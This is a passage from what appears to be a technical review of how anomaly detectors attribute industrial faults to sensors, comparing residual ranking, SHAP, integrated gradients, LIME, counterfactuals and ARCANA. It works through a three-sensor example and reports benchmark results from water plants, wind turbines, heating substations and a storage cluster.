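The reactor temperature dipped briefly, and the two cooling system temperatures immediately rose above their usual levels as the system compensated. The residuals from the first abnormal moments highlighted the reactor temperature and both cooling temperatures. A chart based on the model's code, covering slightly later moments, highlighted the cooling temperatures and the rate of energy release, but not the reactor temperature. A technician with only that chart might have inspected the cooling system, which was working correctly. Someone had to know how the reaction works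 to trace these symptoms to an impurity.

The effects of an event can keep spreading through a physical system after the event has ended. Tsay, Peña and Pankratz, in *Outliers in multivariate time series*, show that a single shock to a system of related series can produce a run of outliers when an analyst looks at each series separately. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* says that methods which rank sensors by the size of their deviation often fall into a "symptom-as-cause" trap. The part that deviates most may be the one that reacts most strongly to a problem elsewhere.

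An operator can often distinguish smearing from physical spread by looking at the sensor's actual readings, which change in physical spread but stay normal in smearing, where only the expected value moves. This doesn't settle every case, because readings from a sensor with a wide normal range can change noticeably and still look ordinary.

A false reading can also cause a real disturbance. If a level sensor wrongly reports that a tank is nearly empty, an automatic controller may open the inlet valve, and the real level will rise. The model's expected values for the valve and the inflow may then be wrong as well.

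Checking each sensor separately avoids smearing but doesn't help when a fault physically spreads through the plant. In the rubber reactor, all the highlighted readings really were abnormal. Calculating the residuals better wouldn't have helped, because no sensor measured the cause. A model that knew which parts of the plant affect which others might narrow down the cause, but Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out that principal component analysis captures only correlation.

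### Why forecasters do better at first

A forecaster has an advantage over an autoencoder because it calculates the expected value before the new reading arrives. If sensor 1 fails at 10:00, the forecast for 10:00 depends only on earlier, correct readings, so sensor 1 gets the full residual of 1 and the healthy sensors get only their usual forecast errors.

At 10:01, the faulty reading is part of the input. How quickly it affects the forecast depends on the forecaster. Suppose a simple forecaster averages each sensor's last ten readings and passes the averages through the same formula the autoencoder uses. Sensor 1 keeps reading 1, while the true value for all three sensors stays at 0.

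| Faulty readings in the input | Residual, sensor 1 | Residual, sensor 2 | Residual, sensor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 9 | 0.42 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.36 | −0.40 | −0.27 |

The forecaster's ranking is right for the first ten minutes. After that, its input contains only readings taken during the fault, and its ranking is wrong in the same way as the autoencoder's. An operator opening the dashboard would go to sensor 1 at 10:05 but to sensor 2 at 10:15.

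Statisticians have studied this effect in simple forecasting formulas for decades. *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (1989) calculates how much a single bad reading increases the error of later forecasts, and attributes part of the increase to a "carry-over effect".

Saving the residuals from the moment the fault began and ranking the sensors by those would therefore make sense. This is easy when a reading suddenly jumps. It is harder with a slow drift, because every early residual is small, and the drifting readings have been in the input for a while by the time the score passes the threshold. Smoothing the errors before comparing them with the threshold, as NASA's spacecraft detector does, also delays the alert. Errors can't spread between channels in that detector, but only because a separate network forecasts each channel without data from the others.

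Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues at the engineering company ABB found the problem in a neural forecaster (*A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, 2019). They trained a recurrent network on data from eight sensors at a petrochemical plant, then added a constant offset to one sensor's readings. When the offset was below about 15% of that sensor's average value, a healthy sensor had the largest share of the error. The software ranked the sensors using 60 readings taken after it had declared a fault, so the faulty values were already in the forecaster's input.

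Smearing may not be the whole explanation. In the linear example, the wrong sensor ranks first however large the fault becomes, while in this test the ranking was correct for faults above 15%. The healthy sensor may have had fairly large errors even without a fault, so a small fault on another sensor could not produce a larger error.

To reduce smearing, Haldimann and colleagues added a penalty during training for forecasts that vary together. In the same example, the faulty sensor then ranked first once its offset reached about 5%. But the penalty made the forecasts less accurate and faults harder to detect, so the researchers suggest training two networks, one to raise the alert and another, with the penalty, to identify the sensor. The operator would get a more accurate ranking, but not from the network that raised the alert.

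### From linear models to deep ones

The smearing formulas and Alcala and Qin's guarantee are proved for linear models. Part of the argument carries over to deep networks, because most respond almost linearly to a small enough change in their input. Suppose raising sensor j by a small amount f changes the expected value for sensor i by Jᵢⱼ·f. A fault of that size on sensor j then adds about −Jᵢⱼ·f to the residual of sensor i, even if sensor i is healthy. In the three-sensor example, Jᵢⱼ is vᵢ·vⱼ.

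Smearing disappears only if Jᵢⱼ is zero, meaning that the expected value for sensor i doesn't respond to sensor j. But engineers build joint models so that one sensor's readings can help estimate another's. Some smearing therefore seems unavoidable in any detector that learns relations between sensors and estimates their values from faulty readings. For a small fault, and ignoring existing errors, smearing gives sensor i a larger error than the faulty sensor j only if Jᵢⱼ is larger in magnitude than 1 − Jⱼⱼ. Whether it is depends on the network and can vary from one window to the next.

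Alcala and Qin's guarantee doesn't easily extend to deep networks, because their proof relies on a symmetry in linear models, where sensor i affects the expected value of sensor j exactly as much as j affects that of i. A deep network need not have this symmetry. A healthy sensor could also be blamed if changing its reading moved the window into one of the regions of low error that Bouman and Heskes found, because the error would then fall sharply.

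Hallgrímsson, Niemann and Lind's *Improved Process Diagnosis Using Fault Contribution Plots from Sparse Autoencoders* also tries to reduce smearing. It proposes autoencoders in which only a few of the code's numbers are active at a time, so that a fault in one sensor should affect the reconstruction of fewer others. This might work well in a plant with several loosely connected sections. But sensors on the same pipe would still share parts of the code, and smearing tends to be worst between closely related sensors.

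## Can an explanation be added after the alert?

A plant with a working detector may not want to replace or retrain it. It can instead add an explanation, often called post hoc, using a separate method that runs after the alert and leaves the detector unchanged. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 102 papers on explaining the models used in maintenance and found that SHAP, a post hoc method, was by far the most common.

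The three sensors from the previous section provide a simple test for an added explanation. Sensor 1 has a fault and reads 1, while sensors 2 and 3 correctly read 0. The autoencoder's total squared error is 0.36, and ranking the sensors by raw error puts sensor 2 first because of smearing. A useful explanation would put sensor 1 first.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. Here the payout is the anomaly score and the players are the sensors. The software starts from a set of readings treated as normal and switches the sensors one at a time to their actual readings. A sensor's share is how much the score rises when that sensor is switched, averaged over every possible order of switching.

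If the reference point is (0, 0, 0), only sensor 1 differs from it, so sensor 1 correctly gets the whole 0.36. But (1, 0.625, 0.415) is also a normal state, which occurs when the load is higher. If that is the reference point, sensor 1 doesn't differ from it and gets nothing. Switching sensor 2 to its actual reading raises the error by 0.29 if it is switched first and by 0.21 if it is switched after sensor 3, so its share is the average, 0.25. Sensor 3 gets the remaining 0.11.

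Thirty sensors have more than a billion combinations, so the software can't try them all. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, tests a sample of combinations and estimates the shares from those. It usually compares the anomaly with a background set of many records instead of a single reference point.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried dividing an autoencoder's total error in this way in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*. In most cases, the inputs with the largest shares also had the largest raw errors. The researchers found this reassuring, but it also means that a slow calculation often produced much the same ranking as the raw errors.

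The chosen method picks the inputs with the largest errors and explains each error separately, using SHAP to find which other inputs moved the expected value. In one example, a detector flags a large prescription of painkillers. The patient's age, good health and recent previous prescription all make a small amount more likely, so they contribute to the error. A recent car accident partly offsets the error because it makes a large amount more plausible.

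For the three sensors, this method would start with sensor 2, whose expected value is 0.40. With average readings as the reference point, it would attribute the whole 0.40 to sensor 1. Sensor 2 would still be at the top of the display, but an operator who read the next column would see that sensor 1 was the source of the problem.

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 artificial anomalies, in which they had altered an input that should have equalled the sum of two others. They counted an explanation as correct if it listed all three inputs. All but seven explanations did, and using a larger background set fixed those seven. This criterion doesn't show whether the method can identify which of the three inputs had been altered.

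They also gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations for 114 suspicious warranty claims. In more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three inputs listed were enough to explain the anomaly. The four experts they interviewed said the explanations helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. All this work used tables of separate records, not time series.

### The reference point can change the culprit

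Sipple and Youssef, who diagnosed the faulty ventilation device and fuel pump, prefer a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the anomaly x to a reference point x′ and adds up how much the detector's output changes because of each sensor along the way. For sensor d,

IG_d = (x′_d − x_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_d (x + s(x′ − x)) ds

where F is the detector's output and s runs from 0 at the anomaly to 1 at the reference point. Their detector is a classifier whose output is near 0 for anomalies and near 1 for normal readings. The shares add up to F(x′) − F(x), so the explanation accounts for the whole difference. The method needs a detector with gradients, which most neural networks have.

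The same formula applies to an autoencoder's error, with the sign reversed because the error is high for anomalies. For the linear autoencoder in the example, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values give identical results. Each sensor's share is its distance from the reference point multiplied by its residual.

| Reference point | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
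| Average load: (0, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher load: (1, 0.625, 0.415) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| The rebuilt readings: (0.64, 0.40, 0.265) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Every row adds up to 0.36, and every reference point is a state that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly. The last row is the same as the raw-error ranking. All three explanations are faithful to the score, but two of them attribute the anomaly at least partly to healthy sensors. If the score is computed from smeared errors, an explanation that is faithful to it won't necessarily remove the smearing.

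To choose the reference point, Sipple and Youssef first collect training examples that the detector classifies as clearly normal, and group them so that each way of running the system, such as heating or cooling, is represented. They then pick the example closest to the anomaly. They acknowledge that this can leave a tie. In one of their diagrams, two normal points are equally far from an anomaly. Using one as the reference attributes the anomaly entirely to the first variable, while using the other attributes it entirely to the second. They regard both attributions as valid.

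They also accept two ways of measuring distance, which point to different sensors in the three-sensor example. Suppose the only candidates are the average-load and higher-load states. The straight-line distance from the anomaly is 1.00 to the average-load state and 0.75 to the higher-load state, so the software would pick the higher-load state and attribute the anomaly to sensors 2 and 3. If the differences are added up sensor by sensor instead, the distances are 1.00 to the average-load state and 1.04 to the higher-load state, so the software would pick the average-load state and attribute the anomaly to sensor 1.

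An engineer who knows the actual load could rule out one of the candidates. The software can do so only if it has a load measurement that doesn't depend on the suspect sensors.

### Fitting a simple model around the anomaly

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case. LIME, the best-known local surrogate method, makes many small changes to the readings, records the detector's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The size of each coefficient shows how strongly the corresponding sensor affects the output near that case.

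If the changes are small and symmetric, the coefficients for the three sensors are about 0.72, −0.80 and −0.53, which are twice the residuals. Sensor 2 ranks first again. Its coefficient correctly shows that raising its reading would reduce the error faster than changing either of the other sensors by the same amount, but this is a poor guide to which sensor is broken.

Sipple and Youssef compared the three methods on 406 anomalous observations from the ventilation device and 448 from the aircraft. Technicians had marked the sensors relevant to each fault, and each marked sensor was labeled with an equal share of the blame. The attribution error is the average difference, over all sensors, between the share a method assigns to a sensor and the sensor's labeled share.

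| Method | Aircraft (16 sensors) | Ventilation device (12 sensors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Integrated gradients did best, but its error percentages make it look more accurate than it was, because they are averaged over many sensors that should receive no blame. An average error of 6.0% over 16 sensors adds up to 0.96. If the method's shares of blame sum to about 1, as they should when the detector is confident, then half of that total, or about 48% of the blame, was misplaced. For the ventilation device, it was about 45%. Some of this may be an uneven split between relevant sensors, which would matter less to a technician than blaming an irrelevant one.

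### Readings that could never occur

SHAP and LIME both use the detector to score readings that nobody measured. Calculating the share for sensor 2 at higher load, for instance, required a score for (1, 0, 0.415), a state the healthy system never enters. Nothing like it appears in a neural network's training data, so the network's output may mean very little. In a plant, replacing only a stopped pump's flow reading with the average flow would produce a set of readings in which water flows through a pump that isn't running.

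In *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021) make the related objection that Kernel SHAP assumes the inputs are independent. Sensor readings in a joint detector usually depend on each other, and the detector relies on that dependence.

In one test, Antwarg and colleagues took 400 anomalies from a dataset of network connections and, in each, replaced the input that had the largest error with its average value. The error should have fallen if an average were a safe stand-in for "normal", but the mean error rose from 0.0005 to 0.0011, presumably because the average didn't fit the rest of the record.

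### Showing a normal version

A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of the window that the detector would accept as normal. The usual way to find one is to adjust the readings step by step until they minimise

score(x′) + λ × distance(x, x′)

where x is the anomalous window, x′ is the altered copy, and λ sets how strongly the method discourages large changes. AR-Pro, the diffusion method described earlier, produces explanations of this kind.

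Such methods tend to change every sensor's readings a little, so it is hard to tell which sensor matters. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, dealt with this by adjusting only the sensors whose errors stayed high for most of the window. They tested the method on a laboratory pump rig with eight sensors and a truck with 11.

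| Data and method | Counterfactuals that passed as normal | Share of sensors changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump rig, all sensors free to change | 72% | 100% |
| Pump rig, selected sensors only | 67% | 16% |
| Truck, all sensors free to change | 93% | 99% |
| Truck, selected sensors only | 99% | 17% |

In one window from the truck, a signal had gone flat although it normally moved almost exactly with another. The counterfactual changed only the flat signal and restored most of the correlation, so an engineer could easily conclude that the sensor was broken. An operator would probably find this counterfactual more useful than a percentage.

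Smearing can also make a method that selects sensors by their errors choose a working sensor. In the three-sensor example, the method might select sensor 2 and raise its reading from 0 to 0.53, which would cut the total error from 0.36 to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.2, this change would pass as a valid counterfactual, and the operator would see a plausible correction to a sensor that works.

A valid counterfactual isn't evidence that the alert is real, either. On the pump rig, Srinivasan and colleagues produced valid counterfactuals for 68% of correct alerts (1,885 of 2,788) and 68% of false ones (1,068 of 1,573).

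Their software took 75,000 optimisation steps to generate explanations. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) avoids this by training a network to produce a counterfactual in one pass, but the paper deals with classifiers and leaves wider tests on multivariate series for later. The quality of counterfactuals is another difficulty. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) say in *GenFacts* that existing methods for multivariate series often generate invalid, implausible or unintuitive ones.

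### ARCANA and the smallest correction

ARCANA, which Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues developed for wind turbines, addresses smearing more directly. It assumes that a fault usually disturbs only a few sensors, and searches for the smallest correction to the readings that would let the autoencoder reconstruct them well. It attributes the anomaly mainly to the sensors that need the most correction.

Ikeda, Ishibashi and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection and Interpretation using Multimodal Autoencoder and Sparse Optimization*, had already used the same idea to monitor computer networks. ARCANA's version minimises

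loss = (1 − α) × ½‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α‖x_corr − x‖₁

where x is the actual set of readings, x_corr is the corrected set, and AE(x_corr) is what the autoencoder makes of it. The first term is the squared error that remains after the correction. The second, the sparsity term, adds up the sizes of the corrections, ignoring their signs. A setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much each term counts.

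The software works as follows:

1. Start with each sensor's reconstruction error as a first guess at the correction.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each correction were slightly larger or smaller.
3. Adjust the corrections to reduce the loss, and repeat.
4. Average the size of each sensor's correction over the period of the anomaly.
5. Divide by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

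In the three-sensor example, one way to restore a normal state is to change sensor 1 from 1 to 0, which has a penalty of 1.00. Another is to leave sensor 1 unchanged and raise the other two to match it, which has a penalty of 0.625 + 0.415 = 1.04. The first penalty is lower by only 0.04, so the method narrowly but correctly attributes the anomaly to sensor 1.

The sparsity term matters because it sums the absolute values of the corrections. If it summed their squares, the full correction with the smallest penalty would move every sensor to its reconstructed value, and the sensors would again be ranked by raw error.

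The margin depends on how many healthy sensors contradict the faulty one. If ten sensors always moved by the same amount and one of them failed, undoing the fault would take 1 unit of change, while adjusting the other nine to match it would take 9. ARCANA should therefore work better where many sensors track the same thing. If the faulty sensor normally moves more than all the related ones combined, the smallest correction changes the healthy sensors instead.

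It can also point to the wrong sensor when two are faulty. If sensors 1 and 2 both read 1 when all three should read 0, undoing both faults means changing the readings by a total of 2.00. Lowering sensor 2 by 0.375 and raising sensor 3 by 0.415 is a smaller change, totaling 0.79, so the method returns that instead. The healthy sensor 3 then gets the most blame and sensor 1 gets none.

All these comparisons are for corrections that remove the whole error. The actual loss allows some error to remain, and Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues set α to 0.8, which penalizes corrections heavily. For the linear autoencoder, the exact minimum of this loss can be calculated for faults of different sizes on sensor 1.

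| Size of the fault | Correction to sensor 1 | Correction to sensor 2 | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 0 | +1.07 | Sensor 2 (healthy) |
| 20 | −7.27 | +1.45 | Sensor 1 (faulty) |

At this setting, a fault of 1 produces no correction. A fault of 12 leads to a correction of sensor 2, the wrong sensor, because it has the largest residual and changing it reduces the error fastest at first. Sensor 1 ranks first only when the fault is larger than about 14. But with α at 0.05, even a fault of 1 gives corrections of −0.83 and +0.02, close to the ideal answer.

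These figures suggest that an engineer should test several values of α on known faults before relying on the ranking. They don't predict the software's errors in practice, because real turbines have far more sensors, their detectors use nonlinear autoencoders, and the software may stop before reaching the exact minimum.

### ARCANA on turbines and heating systems

Ikeda and colleagues tested their version on simulated systems with 1,000 measurements. In one example with ten altered measurements, the method ranked all ten in its top 20, while ranking by raw error put eight in the top 20. They then applied it to a test network of more than 100 machines with 20 recorded failures. Their detector's score crossed the threshold for 16 of the failures. For ten of those, an operator could confirm the connection to the failure by looking at the top-ranked measurements. For the other six, the alert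 came at the right time but the explanation didn't make clear why.

Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues tested ARCANA on data from a 2-megawatt wind turbine with 55 measurements, adding a steadily growing error to the wind speed reading. ARCANA attributed more than 80% of the anomaly to wind speed and less than 10% to any other measurement. The raw errors also ranked wind speed first, but only slightly ahead of a bearing temperature, so in this test ARCANA made the right answer much clearer but didn't change it.

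ARCANA did give a different answer from the raw errors at an offshore wind farm, where technicians had refitted part of a turbine's power converter, which changed the conductivity of its cooling water. The raw errors pointed to a voltage. ARCANA ranked water conductivity first, but attributed only about 12% of the anomaly to it. It ranked a temperature second, which the researchers couldn't explain. They discussed the anomalies with the wind farm's operator and published two of those that proved technically relevant, so these cases don't show how often ARCANA is right.

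In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) applied ARCANA to the equipment that transfers heat from a city's network to individual buildings. Their data came from 93 substations and included service reports describing what had gone wrong. Of the faults they tested, the autoencoder they considered best detected 60% before a customer complained, on average 3.9 days ahead.

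Those figures measure detection. The paper illustrates the explanations with three cases but doesn't score them. In one, a building had no hot water because someone had left the controller in night mode. ARCANA ranked the hot-water temperature setting first, and the plot showed it falling from 65 °C to 10 °C, which is almost enough to diagnose the problem.

In another case, a building had no heating because a pump that charges its hot-water tank was failing. ARCANA attributed 55% of the anomaly to the temperature at the top of the tank, 15% to a valve setting and 12% to the flow from the network. All three were probably abnormal, since the controller seems to have opened the valve to make up for the cold tank. But replacing the temperature sensor would not have restored the heating. ARCANA can remove errors that the autoencoder spreads between variables, but not the physical effects of a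 fault on other parts of the heating system.

### Training the errors to stay local

Engineers can train the detector so that errors spread less, instead of correcting them afterwards. This requires changing the detector, but the operator can then use the residuals directly.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, tried this with sound recordings from a machine that planes wooden boards. They turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is at each moment. During training, they hid 30% of the image in small patches, and the autoencoder had to fill in the hidden parts from the rest. They measured the training error only on those parts, so the network couldn't succeed by copying its input. To check a new recording, they gave the masked autoencoder the whole image.

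Experts marked when the anomaly could be heard in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards. The researchers compared these times with the peaks in six kinds of explanation, including raw errors and integrated gradients. The masked autoencoder's best F-score was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary autoencoder. The masked model was slightly worse at detection, with an average AUC of 0.864 compared with 0.885 over five training runs, though results varied between runs by more than this difference.

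To test faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with the autoencoder's rebuilt version and measured how far the error fell. All six explanation methods scored higher on the masked autoencoder. Its plain error map was the most reliable explanation overall, so the more elaborate methods added little once the errors were better localised.

These results concern when a sound occurred, not which of several sensors failed. They also depend on how the masking is done, since the AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.636 when the patches were four times as wide and high. A rough calculation suggests that hiding inputs could also help identify a failed sensor. If a linear detector hid each of the three sensors in turn and estimated it from the other two, the residuals would be 1.00, −0.53 and −0.30. Sensor 1, the faulty one, would rank first, but the healthy sensors would still have errors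 because their estimates depend on it. Elrashid and colleagues hide parts of the input only during training, so their detector doesn't get the full benefit.

### Following the plant upstream

None of these methods can identify a part that has no sensor. To trace the cold tank back to the charging pump, the software needs a map of what affects what. Engineers can draw this map from the plant's design, with an arrow from each component to whatever it influences.

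After an alert, the software would start at each affected sensor and follow the arrows backwards to look for a component that could explain all the abnormal readings. In the heating case, one path would run from the charging pump to the tank temperature, then to the controller, the valve and the flow from the network. The pump is upstream of all three abnormal measurements, but so is anything else that can make the tank cold or appear cold, including a faulty temperature sensor. The technician would therefore get a short list of possible causes to check.

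Control loops make this harder. The tank temperature affects the valve, but the valve also affects how much heat reaches the tank. If the map includes both arrows, each measurement is upstream of the other, and the software needs other evidence to decide between them, such as which one changed first. The search also depends on the attribution it starts from. If smearing adds a healthy sensor from another part of the building, the only component upstream of all the flagged sensors may be the main heat supply, and the technician would start in the wrong place.

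The expert table that Holly and colleagues used for their refrigeration system is a simple, one-step version of such a map. In tests on eight months of data, the detector found two anomalies, and the table consistently pointed to the same component within each. That is encouraging, but two anomalies are too few to show how often the lookup is right.

Ikeda and colleagues suggest building up this knowledge from past alerts instead. In a dataset of simulated network attacks, they found that attacks of the same type tended to have similar attributions. An operator could therefore label an anomaly after diagnosing it, and the software could suggest the same cause when a similar pattern appeared. In their test network, however, when one machine failed to respond, the sign was a surge of traffic on the machine next to it. Linking the two required someone who knew how the network was connected.

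## How often do explanations name the right sensor?

To measure how often an attribution is right, researchers need anomalies whose source they know. They usually create these by falsifying a reading, forcing a valve open or disconnecting a disk. Then they check where the attribution ranks the part they tampered with.

Fung and colleagues, who also surveyed the seven practitioners, did this with 156 manipulations, each of a single sensor. Of these, 67 come from 47 attacks that operators staged for research on two real water systems in Singapore: SWaT, the 51-sensor treatment plant on which Deng and Hooi tested GDN, and WADI, a distribution network. The other 89 come from a simulated chemical plant, where the researchers shifted one sensor at a time by two to five standard deviations and let the rest of the plant react.

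They trained five detectors on normal data. Three are neural networks that predict the next readings from the last 50: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in the readings. The other two, a linear formula called AR and a method called PASAD, model each sensor separately.

### Scoring a ranking

For each anomaly, Fung and colleagues took the moment when the detector first crossed its threshold, ranked the sensors by raw error and noted the place of the manipulated one. The simplest score is how often that sensor comes first, or in the top five or ten. They also report an average rank:

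AvgRank = mean of (place of the manipulated sensor / number of sensors)

A lower average rank is better, and ordering the sensors at random would give about 0.5. An average rank of 0.2 puts the right sensor roughly 10th in a plant with 51 sensors, but 25th in one with 127, like WADI.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
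| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

All five did better than chance, but even with the CNN, the top-ranked sensor was the wrong one three times out of five.

The percentages cover only the manipulations that each detector noticed. Out of all 156, the CNN both raised an alert and ranked the right sensor first in 40 cases, or 26%. The GRU and the LSTM each did so in 17%. The most any detector could get right was 136, one for each of the 47 attacks and 89 single changes, because some attacks changed several sensors at once and only one sensor can rank first.

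The best detector also depends on the measure. The CNN most often ranked the right sensor first, while the GRU had the best average rank and more often placed the right sensor in the top ten. Part of the GRU's lead may come from the fact that it missed more manipulations, since the ones it detected may have been easier to trace.

AR and PASAD did worst, although they detected the most. Fung and colleagues think the likely reason is that pumps and levels in the plants responded to the manipulation, and a model that checks each sensor separately, as these two do, cannot distinguish a manipulated sensor from one that is reacting to it. Separate checks did well in the simulations by Fuentes-García and colleagues, but there the healthy sensors stayed as they were.

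### Added explanations in a clean test and a real one

Fung and colleagues also tried eight added explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. They first compared them in an artificial test. They took a window of normal readings and treated the detector's prediction from it as the true next reading, making the error zero. Then they shifted one sensor in the window by two standard deviations, so any error had to come from that shift.

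On SWaT with the CNN, the raw errors put the shifted sensor in 16th place on average. Three of the added methods did much better:

- SHAP, at 2.6.
- A saliency map, also at 2.6. It multiplies each reading by how strongly a small change in it would raise the error.
- LEMNA, at 3.8. It is a local surrogate like LIME, but it fits a mixture of simple models instead of a single line.

The test put the raw errors at a disadvantage, however, because the shift affected only the detector's input. The "true" next reading stayed normal, so the fault never gave the shifted sensor a residual of its own, and all the errors came from smearing. The result shows that these methods can trace smeared errors back to their source when there are no other errors.

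The real and simulated attacks took place amid a lot of other activity. At the moment of the alert, SHAP, LEMNA and the saliency map all had a worse average rank than the raw errors with every neural detector. For the CNN, the average rank was 0.187 for the raw errors, 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for the saliency map (lower is better).

### What happened in attack 10

One attack on SWaT, which Fung and colleagues number 10, helps explain this. AIT504 is a chemical sensor in the section that purifies water by reverse osmosis. The attacker raised its reading to 16, which made the section start shutting down.

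The error on AIT504 was too small to raise an alert. As the shutdown continued, other parts of the plant deviated from their expected values, and the GRU's total error crossed the threshold more than 100 seconds after the attack began. By then, all 50 readings in the window came from after the plant had started reacting. The alert was correct, but most of the score came from the consequences of the false reading, so a faithful attribution would have highlighted the parts that were reacting.

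An alert can also come too early for a method to explain it. The CNN detected 52 of its 103 manipulations within the first 50 time steps. If the alert comes at step 5, 45 of the 50 readings in the window are still normal, so a method that looks for unusual input has few abnormal readings to use. LEMNA's average rank for these early alerts was 0.388, not far from what a random order would give.

To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers recalculated the attributions with a window that began exactly when the anomaly did. The table gives the average ranks for the CNN. The middle column leaves out the early alerts, so it covers only 51 manipulations.

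| Method | At the alert | At the alert, early ones left out | Window starts with the anomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw errors | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 |

LEMNA improved from 0.246 to 0.112, which in a plant the size of SWaT is the difference between ranking the right sensor 13th and ranking it 6th. It improved from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM, and became the best method for all three detectors.

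An operator can't use this timing, because nobody in the control room knows when the anomaly began. The researchers took the starting time from the dataset's labels, but the detector gives only the time of the alert, which may be two seconds or ten minutes later. An engineer could search the records for the moment when a sensor first jumped, but many series change in a busy plant, and the attribution was supposed to identify which change started the trouble.

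Waiting is more practical. The middle column suggests that early alerts caused most of LEMNA's loss of accuracy, and an operator can turn an early alert into a later one by letting the window fill up. Waiting wouldn't have helped with attack 10, where the alert was already late.

The results for raw errors are harder to interpret. When the researchers followed the same manipulations over time, the raw-error ranking started out fairly accurate and got worse, as it does for the simple forecaster in the three-sensor example. Yet across different manipulations, the CNN's raw errors did worst on early alerts (0.253) and best on those after 100 steps (0.095). The two groups contain different attacks, so they may differ in difficulty. Some of the early alerts may also have had little to do with the manipulation. Attacks on SWaT often follow closely on one another, and a score that is still high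 from the last attack would count as an immediate detection of the next.

LEMNA worked about as well on manipulations that the CNN had missed (0.106) as on those it had detected, while the raw errors did worse, at 0.334. So if engineers learn of an incident some other way and know roughly when it began, they could still get a useful ranking of sensors from the stored data.

### Small faults, valves and slow drifts

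Larger manipulations were easier to trace with every method. They ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations, and the logarithm of their size correlated with the average rank at −0.34 for the CNN's raw errors and −0.54 for LEMNA. But operators probably need the least help with large manipulations, which tend to be obvious on an ordinary trend display.

The kind of part mattered as well. These are the CNN's average ranks, again with a window that starts with the anomaly.

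| Manipulated part | Raw errors | LEMNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring instrument | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous setting | 0.306 | 0.034 |
| Actuator with fixed states, such as an on/off valve | 0.330 | 0.291 |

LEMNA was excellent at tracing anomalies to a continuous actuator but poor at tracing them to an on/off valve. Fung and colleagues suspect this is because the methods treat a valve's state as an ordinary number. A method that tests small changes will evaluate the detector with the valve at 1.3, for example, when the valve can only be at 1 or 2.

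Attacks on several parts at once were also difficult to explain. LEMNA's average rank with the CNN was 0.070 when the attacker changed one part and 0.252 when the attacker changed more than one.

The most worrying result for ordinary maintenance is that explanations got worse when sensor values drifted slowly instead of jumping. In a small side experiment on the simulated chemical plant, the researchers replaced sudden jumps with slow ramps that ended at the same value. In the five cases that every detector caught in every form, the CNN's average detection delay grew from 200 seconds to 1,232. LEMNA's average rank went from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than ranking the sensors at random, while the average rank from raw errors rose only from 0.075 to 0.147. The researchers had stealthy attackers in mind, but a fouling filter or an ageing instrument also drifts slowly. Although five cases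 are too few to settle much, they suggest that tests made up of sudden jumps will make LEMNA in particular look more accurate than it is.

Since each method had its own weaknesses, Fung and colleagues put the raw errors, the saliency map and LEMNA on a common scale and summed them. They gave the saliency map and LEMNA extra weight for actuators, where raw errors do badly. The combination beat each of its parts at most points in time, whether or not the attack's starting time was known. When it was unknown, the combination did best with an extra weight of 2.5, between 25 and 50 seconds after the alert. They chose this setting by comparing results on the same attacks, so it might help less at another plant.

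### A storage cluster with labelled failures

Stanzione and colleagues got much worse results on SHAD, the storage-cluster dataset they used to compare detectors. Each of the cluster's three storage servers has four data disks and runs six storage nodes, which are software processes that store and fetch data. The dataset contains 215 runs, each lasting 18 hours under the same workload. It records 171 metrics once a minute, which gives about 1,000 readings per metric in each run. Of the runs, 83 are normal. In the others, the team disconnected disks (38 runs), cut off or slowed down servers (48) or killed storage nodes (46).

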